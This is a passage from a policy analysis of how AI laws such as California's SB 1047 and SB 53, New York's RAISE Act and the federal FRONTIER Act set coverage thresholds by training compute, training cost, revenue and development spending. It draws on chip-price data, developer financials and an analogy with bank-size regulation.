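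California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) accepts in its findings that models developed by smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. PSI is a different case because the model came from Anthropic, one of the largest developers. Any sensible test of firm size would cover Anthropic, and it could decide who used the model and on what terms. A developer-level trigger therefore covers the source of the capability, even though it misses the firm that used it. To be effective here, the law would also have to cover outside access to unreleased models, because duties that began only with a public release would have come too late.

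How well this works depends on how much PSI's system added, and Aaronson doesn't know how much it contributed compared with the model. If the model accounted for nearly all of the capability, Anthropic could have discovered most of it in its own tests. But if PSI's system made a large difference, those tests could have underestimated what the model would do when a customer used it, because the system is proprietary and Anthropic may not have been able to test with it. Anthropic could still monitor the requests and cut off access. If a start-up built such a system around an open-weight model and ran it on its own hardware, the model's developer could do neither.

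## Chip prices and training-cost thresholds

In 2024, the falling price of computation led California's legislators to add a dollar test to a bill that already had a compute threshold.

### Why SB 1047 gained a dollar test

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, at first had no cost test. According to a California State Senate press release, a system at the 10^26 FLOP threshold would cost over $100 million to train, so the threshold seemed enough to keep small firms out. But that depended on prices at the time, and perhaps the most common criticism of the bill's trigger, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, was that it would cover too much as prices fell.

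Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* that Wiener announced the dollar test at a town hall. A model would now have to meet both tests to be covered. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the computation had to cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

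The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes an earlier definition that also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained above the threshold. The final bill had no such clause, so it accounted for cheaper chips but not for better algorithms.

### What 10^26 FLOP costs

A developer who rents chips can estimate the cost of a run from the hourly price:

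cost = (training compute ÷ operations per chip-hour) × rent per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still widely used, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips average less than their peak rate because they spend much of a training run waiting for data. If an H100 averages 40 percent of its peak, it completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours.

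| Rent per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Training compute that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $278 million | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

At chip prices above $1.44 an hour, the dollar test makes no difference, because every run that exceeds the compute threshold also costs more than $100 million. Below that price, the dollar test exempts some runs that exceed the compute threshold. At 50 cents an hour, a start-up with $35 million could exceed California's compute threshold, and only the dollar test would exempt it from the law.

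Using the prices and specifications of chips sold each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent. If chip rental prices fell at the same rate from $2 an hour, the cost of 10^26 FLOP would drop below $100 million in about ten months.

Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures are based on peak speeds from specification sheets, which real training runs don't reach.

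### How a dollar line misses capable models

The dollar test reduces over-coverage but worsens under-coverage. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a run of 10^27 FLOP, which costs $1.39 billion at $2 an hour. The table assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that computation gets cheaper at Epoch AI's rate.

| Years later | Training compute needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
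| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | $1.39 billion |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP | $311 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | $70 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $16 million |

A new model with this capability would fall below SB 1047's dollar threshold after about 1.8 years and below the compute threshold after 2.1 years, so adding the dollar test shortens coverage by about four months. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the model would fall below both thresholds after about a year, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

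The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) and other opponents of SB 1047 raised the same problem in a joint letter. They objected that a company could be regulated for a model while a competitor that trained one six months later, at lower cost, was not. At the rates in the table, costs fall by about half in six months, so the competitor could avoid regulation if the original model had cost up to about $210 million, but not if it had cost $500 million.

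A training-cost threshold is better at continuing to cover the leading developers. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projected that the cost of a fixed capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Meanwhile, the cost of the largest training runs was doubling about every ten months, which would make them 64 times as expensive after five years. In early 2024, CNAS put the cost of a frontier model's final training run at tens of millions of dollars. The estimate of about $500 million in this year's *International AI Safety Report* suggests that costs have kept rising quickly, and a $100 million threshold would still cover a run of that size.

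From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold if it became too high. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged that legislation might be needed if 10^26 FLOP came to cost less than $100 million and models trained with that much compute proved dangerous.

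The cost test would also have limited what the agency could achieve by lowering the compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to Europe's 10^25, the bill still would not have covered models trained with less than 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because they would have cost less than $100 million to train. The bill also adjusted the dollar threshold each year for consumer inflation, which would normally have raised the threshold even as computation became cheaper.

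### Rising rents in 2026

AI chip rental prices rose during 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 cost slightly under $5 an hour in January and about $5.50 to $5.80 by August, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*. Prices for older chips rose too. On 7 September, the trading platform Ornn listed the H100 at $3.28 an hour, 22 percent more than a month earlier. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributed the rise to firms that couldn't get enough of the newer chips.

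The cloud company Nebius then raised its on-demand prices by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* lists increases from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that one measure of the B200's rental price had reached $9.52 by 28 November. These sources use different measures, so the apparent near-doubling of the B200's price since January is approximate.

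Prices rose over the year, with short dips. The B300, a newer Blackwell chip, became 5.7 percent cheaper in the last week of November, and the H100's price had moved between about $2.50 and over $3 within a single month.

At Ornn's September price, 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost about $228 million under the earlier assumptions. Renting newer chips would have saved little. The B200 performs about 2.25 times as many operations a second as the H100, but Ornn listed it at $6.75 an hour, a little over twice the H100's rent, so a renter would get only about a tenth more computation per dollar. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that buyers of the GB200, which is from the same generation as the B200, got 76 percent more performance per dollar than H100 buyers in late 2025. In a shortage, the owners of new chips can keep most of that gain by charging higher rents.

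The assumption that chip prices would fall was therefore wrong in 2026 for firms that rent chips. SB 1047's dollar test would have exempted few, if any, runs above 10^26 FLOP, because ordinary runs of that size cost far more than $100 million. But training a model to a given level of capability could still become cheaper. If chip rental prices doubled in a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, the cost would fall by a third.

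The rise in chip rental prices is probably temporary. It came from a shortage, at a time when data centres were also making memory scarce, and isn't evidence that chip designers had stopped improving performance per dollar. Epoch AI's data show that performance per dollar can improve rapidly after more than a year of near-stagnation. But the data end in 2025 and cover purchase prices, so they can't show when rental prices will fall again. A legislator setting a threshold in dollars should allow for several years in which prices don't follow the long-run trend.

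### What counts as the cost of training

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives a training cost of $5.576 million. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The report says the total covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data.

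The rent was hypothetical, because DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. At $28,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for an H100 in 2024, those chips would have cost about $57 million. Training took only about 57 days, so if DeepSeek spread the purchase price evenly over four years, V3's share would be about $2.2 million, before electricity, buildings and networking. The same run would therefore cost about $2.2 million counting only V3's share of the chip price, $5.6 million at the hypothetical rent, or $57 million counting the full chip price.

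Including experiments and failed runs can change the total just as much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost $100 million, but CNAS notes that this figure may cover earlier experiments as well as the final run. Researchers may also work on several models, so a company would have to decide how much of each salary to count toward each one.

SB 1047 avoided some of these problems by counting only computation and pricing it at cloud rates, whether the developer owned its chips or rented them. This also kept large firms from using cheaper hardware to stay under the threshold. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e chips deliver about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners directly and avoids Nvidia's profit margin. Under a test based on actual spending, Google could have run the same computation as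 a rival and stayed below the threshold.

But the bill did not specify which market price to average. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 in a sample of advertised rates, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A developer that trained partly at 8-bit precision might need only 35 million H100-hours for 10^26 FLOP. That run would cost about $95 million at the transaction price and $123 million at the advertised price, so SB 1047 would have covered the model only if the advertised price were used.

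The cost could also depend on when the run started. At Ornn's prices, the same run would have cost about $93 million if it began in early August and $114 million a month later. A developer near the threshold would have had reason to choose the lower price or the earlier date. Opponents predicted in their letter that regulators would respond by investigating companies' finances.

Legislators could close some of these gaps by also counting the cost of experiments, failed runs and staff. But the more of these shared costs a law counts, the closer it comes to a developer-level trigger based on total research spending.

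### Why New York dropped its cost test

New York's RAISE bill began with nearly the same two tests as SB 1047. The version introduced in the State Senate counted a model as frontier only if its training used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. By the time the governor signed the Act in December 2025, the $100 million threshold applied to a developer's combined spending on frontier models.

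The March 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed the cost tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, and notes that closer agreement with California might make it easier for companies to comply in both states.

New York's governor objected that the original bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on changes with the legislature, which then adopted much of California's wording. Neither the memorandum, as quoted, nor the law firms' accounts mention falling chip prices or the difficulty of measuring training costs. New York's decision is therefore weak evidence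 that cost tests had failed. It seems more likely that New York dropped the tests because California's law didn't have them.

The change affects small firms that can afford a large run. Under the original Act, a start-up that spent $50 million on a single run above 10^26 FLOP, and nothing on other frontier models, would have been exempt. From January 2027, such a start-up will have the basic duties of a frontier developer, and the stricter ones only if its annual revenue passes $500 million.

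## How measures of firm size change over time

A threshold based on a developer's whole budget doesn't depend on how the developer makes progress. If a company moves money from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its pretraining runs may shrink while its total spending stays the same. This is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan expect firm size to remain a meaningful measure when training compute does not. They also expect the leading companies to change more slowly than their models, and they think legislators and regulators, most of whom are generalists, will find company budgets easier to follow than training methods. They estimate that there are only five to ten companies to follow in the United States.

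They offered no figures for how quickly budgets change. Leaked accounts and stock-market filings have since supplied some.

### Revenue and spending since 2024

| Developer | Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion | $12.4 billion in six months |
| OpenAI | Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion | $8.6 billion in three months |
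| Anthropic | Revenue | About $0.38 billion | Nearly $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion in six months |
| Anthropic | All operating costs | About $3.4 billion | $12.7 billion | About $17 billion in six months |

OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from audited accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published details from these accounts, and the Financial Times confirmed those details. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) gives the revenue for both years, and RTTNews gives the research spending. The 2026 revenue figures come from *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026). The 2026 research spending figure covers the first quarter and comes from *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026).

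*We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) summarises Reuters' account of a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, and *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) covers the public version. The figure for Anthropic's 2024 revenue is approximate because it is calculated from the statement that revenue grew 12-fold in 2025. Adding the 2024 operating loss of $2.98 billion to that revenue gives the year's total costs. These include the cost of serving customers, and the reports don't list development separately. But if Anthropic had spent less than $1 billion on development in 2024, its other costs would have been about $2.4 billion or more, over six times its revenue.

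The next table applies two thresholds to a wider group: California's $500 million in revenue and the $1 billion a year in development spending from Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording.

| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | Development spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2025 and 2026 | Almost certainly all three years |
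| Google and Meta | All three years | Almost certainly all three years |
| xAI, counted with SpaceX | All three years | Probably all three years |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Not in 2024 or 2025 | Not in 2024 or 2025 |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | No public accounts | No public accounts |

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and Meta about $165 billion, so any plausible revenue threshold would cover both. Neither publishes a separate figure for AI development. xAI has belonged to SpaceX since early 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, SpaceX's revenue grew 33 percent to $18.67 billion in 2025, which implies about $14 billion the year before. In the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings, Zhipu and MiniMax reported 2024 revenues of roughly $43 million and $31 million, and research spending of roughly $300 million and $190 million. Both would have been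 below California's threshold even with ten times as much revenue.

The list of these developers above the spending threshold is stable. No company with available figures crossed the threshold in either direction, and the American companies above it include all those usually ranked at the frontier. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models and very likely spend enough to qualify, which would bring the American total to seven. That total fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate and the "handful of companies" that a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act promised in the statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

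The thresholds match the most capable models less closely outside the United States. Zhipu and MiniMax were below both thresholds when their models could already compete with American ones on price and, on some tasks, quality. DeepSeek is harder to classify because its founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose revenue would count towards DeepSeek's under the American affiliate rules.

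The revenue threshold did worse, because it would have missed Anthropic. If California's law had been in force in 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have kept it outside the stricter tier all year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, one of the two models above 10^26 FLOP on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. InterCapital puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $1 billion by the end of 2024, which was already twice the threshold.

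The choice of revenue threshold mattered as much as the delay. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 in July 2025 set the threshold at $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. A later Assembly analysis gives it as $500 million. Within a few months, and before the law had applied to anyone, legislators had raised the threshold from below to above the 2024 revenue of Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers.

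A spending test avoids this error, because developers spend heavily before they earn much. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording includes planned spending, so the test could apply before last year's accounts are available. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two approaches, because its large tier considers both spending and revenue. Anthropic would almost certainly have met that tier by the end of 2024, when it had spent well over $1 billion and earned more than the required $50 million. But the revenue floor would exempt a developer with no sales, whatever it spent. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, reportedly raised about $3 billion within a year while offering no product. Even if it had spent all of that on a training run above 10^26 FLOP, it would have remained outside the federal bill's large tier and the state laws' stricter tier.

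### How quickly the thresholds fall behind

Even if the list of leading companies stays the same, a $1 billion threshold for research and development spending now covers companies that are much smaller relative to OpenAI than it did in 2024. That amount was 13 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025, and it would be 3 percent at the rate of early 2026.

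The table compares this drift with that of the model-based thresholds. The last column shows how long each threshold would take to shrink tenfold relative to the leader if the leader kept growing at the same rate.

| Threshold | What grows, and by how much a year | Time to fall tenfold behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Largest training run, 5 times | 1.4 years |
| $100 million for one model | Cost of the largest run, 3.6 times | 1.8 years |
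| $500 million in revenue | OpenAI's revenue in 2025, 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| $1 billion in development spending | OpenAI's research spending in 2025, 2.5 times | 2.6 years |
| $1 billion in development spending | The same at the pace of early 2026, 1.8 times | 3.9 years |

By this measure, a revenue threshold has become outdated about as fast as a training-cost threshold, and a spending threshold has lasted between two and three times as long as a compute threshold. This only modestly supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim. The comparison uses one company's accounts, and the result for revenue would be worse with Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, and at a constant rate it would grow tenfold relative to any fixed threshold in eleven months.

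But a threshold that the leading developer has outgrown covers too many developers only if others outgrow it too. Compute and spending thresholds differ more in this respect than the table shows. As chips get cheaper, a developer with a constant budget will eventually pass any fixed compute threshold. It will pass a spending threshold only if it raises its budget, so a developer that keeps spending $100 million a year on AI will never pass a threshold of $1 billion.

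How soon other companies cross depends on their own growth. A developer at a tenth of the threshold reaches it after

t = ln(10) / ln(yearly growth)

years. If its spending triples each year, it takes 2.1 years. If its spending grows 10 percent a year, like that of a healthy established company, it takes 24. So a spending threshold would stay accurate for decades in an ordinary industry and for a few years in a boom. Since the public figures describe mostly the leaders, they can't show how many followers are now approaching $1 billion.

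Growth depends partly on technology. Better models bring in more customers, and investors fund larger budgets because they expect better models. Inflation has little effect. At 3 percent a year, $1 billion loses about 14 percent of its purchasing power in five years and takes 23 years to lose half. Indexing the threshold to consumer prices would therefore correct almost none of the drift in the table.

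As with a training-cost threshold, developers just under a spending threshold become more capable every year, because technology improves and the same money buys more.

The leading developers, at least, are unlikely to become too small to be covered. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and must pay about 80 percent of that regardless of how much it uses. The obligatory payments average roughly $41 billion a year. Part of that will go on serving customers, but even a small share spent on development would be far above $1 billion.

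The same commitments could cause a developer to collapse suddenly. Franzen notes that usage-based sales, which customers can stop at any time, supplied 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A developer whose customers left might cut its research to almost nothing or go bankrupt, while its models' weights remained as dangerous as before. A test based on one calendar year's spending could stop covering such a company within a year or two, just as its security staff were leaving. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month totals would keep it covered for longer.

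### Revenue and spending as legal measurements

Ball and Ramakrishnan maintain that company budgets are easy to understand, but outsiders can't always see them. OpenAI's research spending for 2024 became public in June 2026, through a leak. A legislator who wanted to know in early 2025 which developers spent over $1 billion would have had to rely on press estimates. A law can require developers to report their figures, though it still needs to define them. Auditors already check the accounts behind these figures, which is an advantage over counts of training compute.

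Reported revenue depends on accounting choices. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay through cloud partners such as Amazon as revenue and treats the partner's share as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some comparable sales. If two developers each sold $600 million of services through a partner that keeps 30 percent, the one using Anthropic's method would report $600 million and exceed California's threshold, while the one using OpenAI's would report $420 million and fall below it.

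California also counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, as the newsletter post *More on SB 53* points out. A mining company with $600 million in sales would therefore be in the stricter tier if it trained a large model, while a specialist laboratory with a better model and $400 million in sales would not. Thousands of companies exceed $500 million in revenue, so the revenue test identifies frontier developers only when combined with a compute test.

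A developer's yearly spending depends on when its purchases count. A new developer might buy $3 billion of chips, use them only for training and pay its researchers $200 million a year. If the whole purchase counts in the first year, its spending that year is $3.2 billion. If the developer spreads the cost over four years, as company accounts normally do, the yearly figure is $950 million, just below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. Their sample wording refers only to what a developer "has spent", which does not make clear which figure applies. The U.S. House of Representatives bill settles the point by counting amounts paid or incurred, whether the developer expenses them at once or spreads them over several years.

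These disputes resemble the ones about training compute, but fewer companies have a reason to start them, because only a developer near the threshold can gain from one. OpenAI's research spending in 2025 was 19 times the threshold, so no accounting method could have brought it below. If the leading developers are far above the threshold and most other companies are far below it, few will be near it.

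### Splitting a company in two

A developer might try to escape a firm-size test by splitting itself up. If a company that spends $1.8 billion on AI research gives half of the work to a sister company, each spends $900 million and neither passes a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and answer that other areas of law have long dealt with similar tricks.

They cite several legal doctrines. Under veil piercing, a court disregards the legal separation between a company and its owners, usually because the owners have abused it. Under substantive consolidation, a bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Courts apply both remedies sparingly, after a dispute has begun. Labour law's integrated enterprise test is closer to what a regulator needs, because it treats nominally separate companies as one employer if they share ownership, management,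 operations and control over staff.

Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25 percent of a class of voting shares, can elect most of the directors, or has a controlling influence over management. Regulators can apply these tests as soon as a company restructures, without proving that it meant to evade regulation.

The affiliate rules in the AI laws follow the same approach. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the two sister companies in the example would count as one and remain covered, whether their common owner controlled them directly or through intermediaries. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower definition, under which an affiliate is an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or stands in the corresponding relation to it. Read literally, this leaves out the simplest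 case, a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court might well read the clause to include direct control, but the drafters could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

Deciding who controls an AI developer is a harder problem. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust with no financial interest in the company that can elect a majority of its directors. After the share offering, a separate company owned by the founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Under a test like the one in banking law, both the trust and the founders' company could count as controllers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, supply it, buy from it and compete with it. Lawyers disagree about whether a minority stake combined with that much commercial influence amounts to control.

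Whether investors' size counts toward a developer's makes no difference for Anthropic, which exceeds every threshold on its own, but it could matter for a new laboratory. Suppose three technology companies each own a third of a start-up and supply it with chips, and none can direct it without the others. If none of them is considered to control the start-up, only its own size counts. Its recorded spending might also be very low if its owners pay for the training runs and license the results to it.

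Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that a sham structure would be obvious. This is persuasive for an existing leader, whose staff, investors and customers would notice if it split in two. It is less persuasive for a company that has had an unusual structure from the start. For such cases, Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would let a regulator designate individual entrants "plainly structured to evade the rules". This would give the regulator discretion, which a fixed number is supposed to limit, but most companies' status would still be predictable if the power were reserved for clear evasion.

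Thomas also warns that incumbents have an interest in where the boundary falls, because it determines who pays for compliance and, under his proposal for a self-regulating industry body, who votes on the rules. He notes that Anthropic's own policy paper favours firm-level financial tests. Bank regulation provides a longer record of what happens when companies near a size threshold try to move it.

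### The record of American banking

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress sorted banks partly by size. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to impose stricter standards on bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards included stress tests, plans for an orderly closure and liquidity rules, which set how much cash and easily sold assets a bank must hold to cover withdrawals.

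In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards where needed for banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion, but the Federal Reserve relaxed many of those standards in 2019. Consumer prices had risen only about 15 percent since 2010, so adjusting the old threshold for inflation would have raised it to about $58 billion. Congress went further because supporters of the change thought most mid-sized banks posed little danger to the financial system. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked for a higher threshold in a 2015 statement to the Senate.

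Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next morning. The bank had about $209 billion in assets, more than four times the original threshold but below the new one.

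The Federal Reserve published its review of the failure seven weeks later. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review, which first blamed the bank's managers and directors for failing to control basic risks. It then criticised the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for being slow to recognise the bank's weaknesses and slow to make it fix those they had found. The review also concluded that the changes after 2018 had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023.

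Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, oversaw the 2019 rules and disputed that they contributed to the failure. The Bank Policy Institute, an association of large banks, argued that the review's own evidence pointed to bad management and poor supervision. The critics have a reasonable case. Supervisors had already found serious faults and had the power to act on them. The stress tests of the time mostly simulated recessions with low interest rates, so they might not have revealed losses from rising rates. Still, a liquidity shortfall three months before the run would have clearly broken a rule, and that is harder to ignore than an examiner's warning. The change in the threshold probably removed a chance to prevent the failure but wasn't its main cause.

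The $50 billion threshold lasted eight years without amendment, which nobody expects of a compute threshold. But neither its durability nor its replacement shows that it was set at the right level. Congress changed it after a political argument about which banks were dangerous, and a size test alone can't settle that argument. A company just under the threshold also has the motive and the money to take part in the argument.

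Size thresholds can also lag behind rapid growth. The Federal Reserve assigned banks to size classes using average assets over four quarters and then gave them time to adjust, so Silicon Valley Bank would have faced its first stress test in 2024, about three years after it passed $100 billion in assets. The bank had tripled in size in two years, which is extraordinary for a bank, but Anthropic's revenue grew four times as much in half the time. In AI, an averaging rule that protects companies from a sudden change of status would exempt the fastest-growing developers when their capabilities were changing most.

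The comparison with banks is limited in some important ways. A bank's assets are closely related to the damage its failure can do, since larger banks owe more money to more people, but an AI developer's revenue isn't related in this way to the harm its model could cause. Banks also report their assets every quarter in a standard form, while no comparable standard exists for spending on AI development. Finally, a thief could copy a large developer's model onto a small firm's computers, whereas a large bank's balance sheet can't be copied to a small bank.

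American regulators also examine every bank, and a bank's size determines how strict the supervision is. A misplaced size threshold therefore leaves a bank with lighter oversight, but a developer below both the firm-size and compute thresholds in the American AI laws has no duties under them.

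## How existing laws combine the tests and revise them

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that legislators use company size to decide which developers to regulate, and that they give rules about models less weight without dropping them altogether. But the American laws and bills still use compute to determine whether a developer has any duties, and use firm size only to determine how many.

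### What a joint trigger catches and misses

A joint trigger misses every developer that either of its tests misses, and it wrongly includes a developer only if both tests do.

Adding a firm-size test corrects much of a compute threshold's over-coverage, because a developer that trains a large model on a modest budget fails the size test. But a law that requires both tests to be met still misses every capable model below the compute threshold.

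Under SB 53's compute test, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a person who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the 10^26 threshold.

The wording about who used the computing power protects companies that adapt models trained by others. A model's compute count includes its original training run, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is arguably a frontier model. But the company that fine-tuned it used only a tiny part of that compute, so it doesn't become a frontier developer.

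The FRONTIER Act has three nested tiers, each adding to the duties of the tier below. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer must pass all three tests (compute, revenue and spending) to reach the large or very large tier. The spending test requires at least $1 billion in AI development spending for the large tier and at least $10 billion for the very large tier.

Developers would recalculate their 36-month totals on the first day of every month. A company that starts spending $100 million a month on AI development would reach $1 billion after ten months. After the bill's first year, it would then have 90 days to publish a risk framework if it also had enough revenue. California's law is slower, since a company whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in February does not enter the stricter tier until the following January.

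The size tests make little difference for the leading companies. OpenAI spent about $27 billion on research and development in 2024 and 2025 and earned $16.8 billion, which puts it well into the bill's top tier. The tests matter more for developers with an unusual mix of size and compute. The table applies the tests to four invented developers, assuming each spreads its spending evenly over three years. The last column uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold of $1 billion a year.

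| Developer | AI development spending over three years | Yearly revenue | Largest training run | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Purely developer-level trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big spender | $5 billion | $1 billion | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | No duties | Covered |
| Laboratory with no product | $3.6 billion | None | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered |
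| Start-up with one large run | $400 million | None | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Small start-up | $50 million | $10 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | No duties | Not covered |

The big spender's revenue is twice the threshold for California's stricter tier, and its spending is five times the threshold for the federal bill's large tier, but it has no duties under either. A start-up that has spent less than a tenth as much has to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

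OpenAI was probably in the big spender's position in early 2025, because Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, its largest known model, was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Unless OpenAI had already started a larger training run, neither set of rules would have applied to it.

The leaders have since moved further above the threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. The gap now matters mainly for companies just behind them. If the big spender's training runs grew 2.5-fold a year, one would pass 10^26 FLOP in about three months, and both sets of rules would apply from the day that run started.

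A developer could also choose to stay below the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, cutting a planned run from 10^26 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP would set the developer back by about two and a half months of algorithmic progress. Some companies might accept that delay to avoid registration, audits and public reports.

### Small models from a large developer

Both the California law and the federal bill define a frontier developer as one that "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. A company that trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and has built only smaller models since is still a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to its frontier models. The table lists the main duties in the FRONTIER Act.

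| Duty | Who has it | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | New or substantially modified frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | Incidents involving frontier models |
| Publish and follow a risk framework, with a yearly audit | Large and very large developers | "Each frontier model" of the developer |
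| Report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large and very large developers | Frontier models |
| Register with the Commerce Department | Large and very large developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model |
| Retain a licensed outside assessor | Very large developers | The company's governance and risk monitoring, judged by the risks of its frontier models |

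The company could therefore release later models without a transparency report, even if they were more capable than the 2025 one. If it retired the 2025 model, it could also let its registration lapse, because it would no longer be operating a frontier model. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This emergency power would not cover a smaller model with the same abilities.

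The outside assessor comes closest to examining the whole company. An assessor who looks at security, staff responsibilities and risk monitoring will probably find weaknesses that affect every model. But under the bill, assessors judge whether a frontier model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so they have no clear mandate to object to a dangerous small model.

California's definitions have the same effect. They define a catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and every kind of critical safety incident also involves a frontier model. Legislators chose this limit. An Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' concerns.

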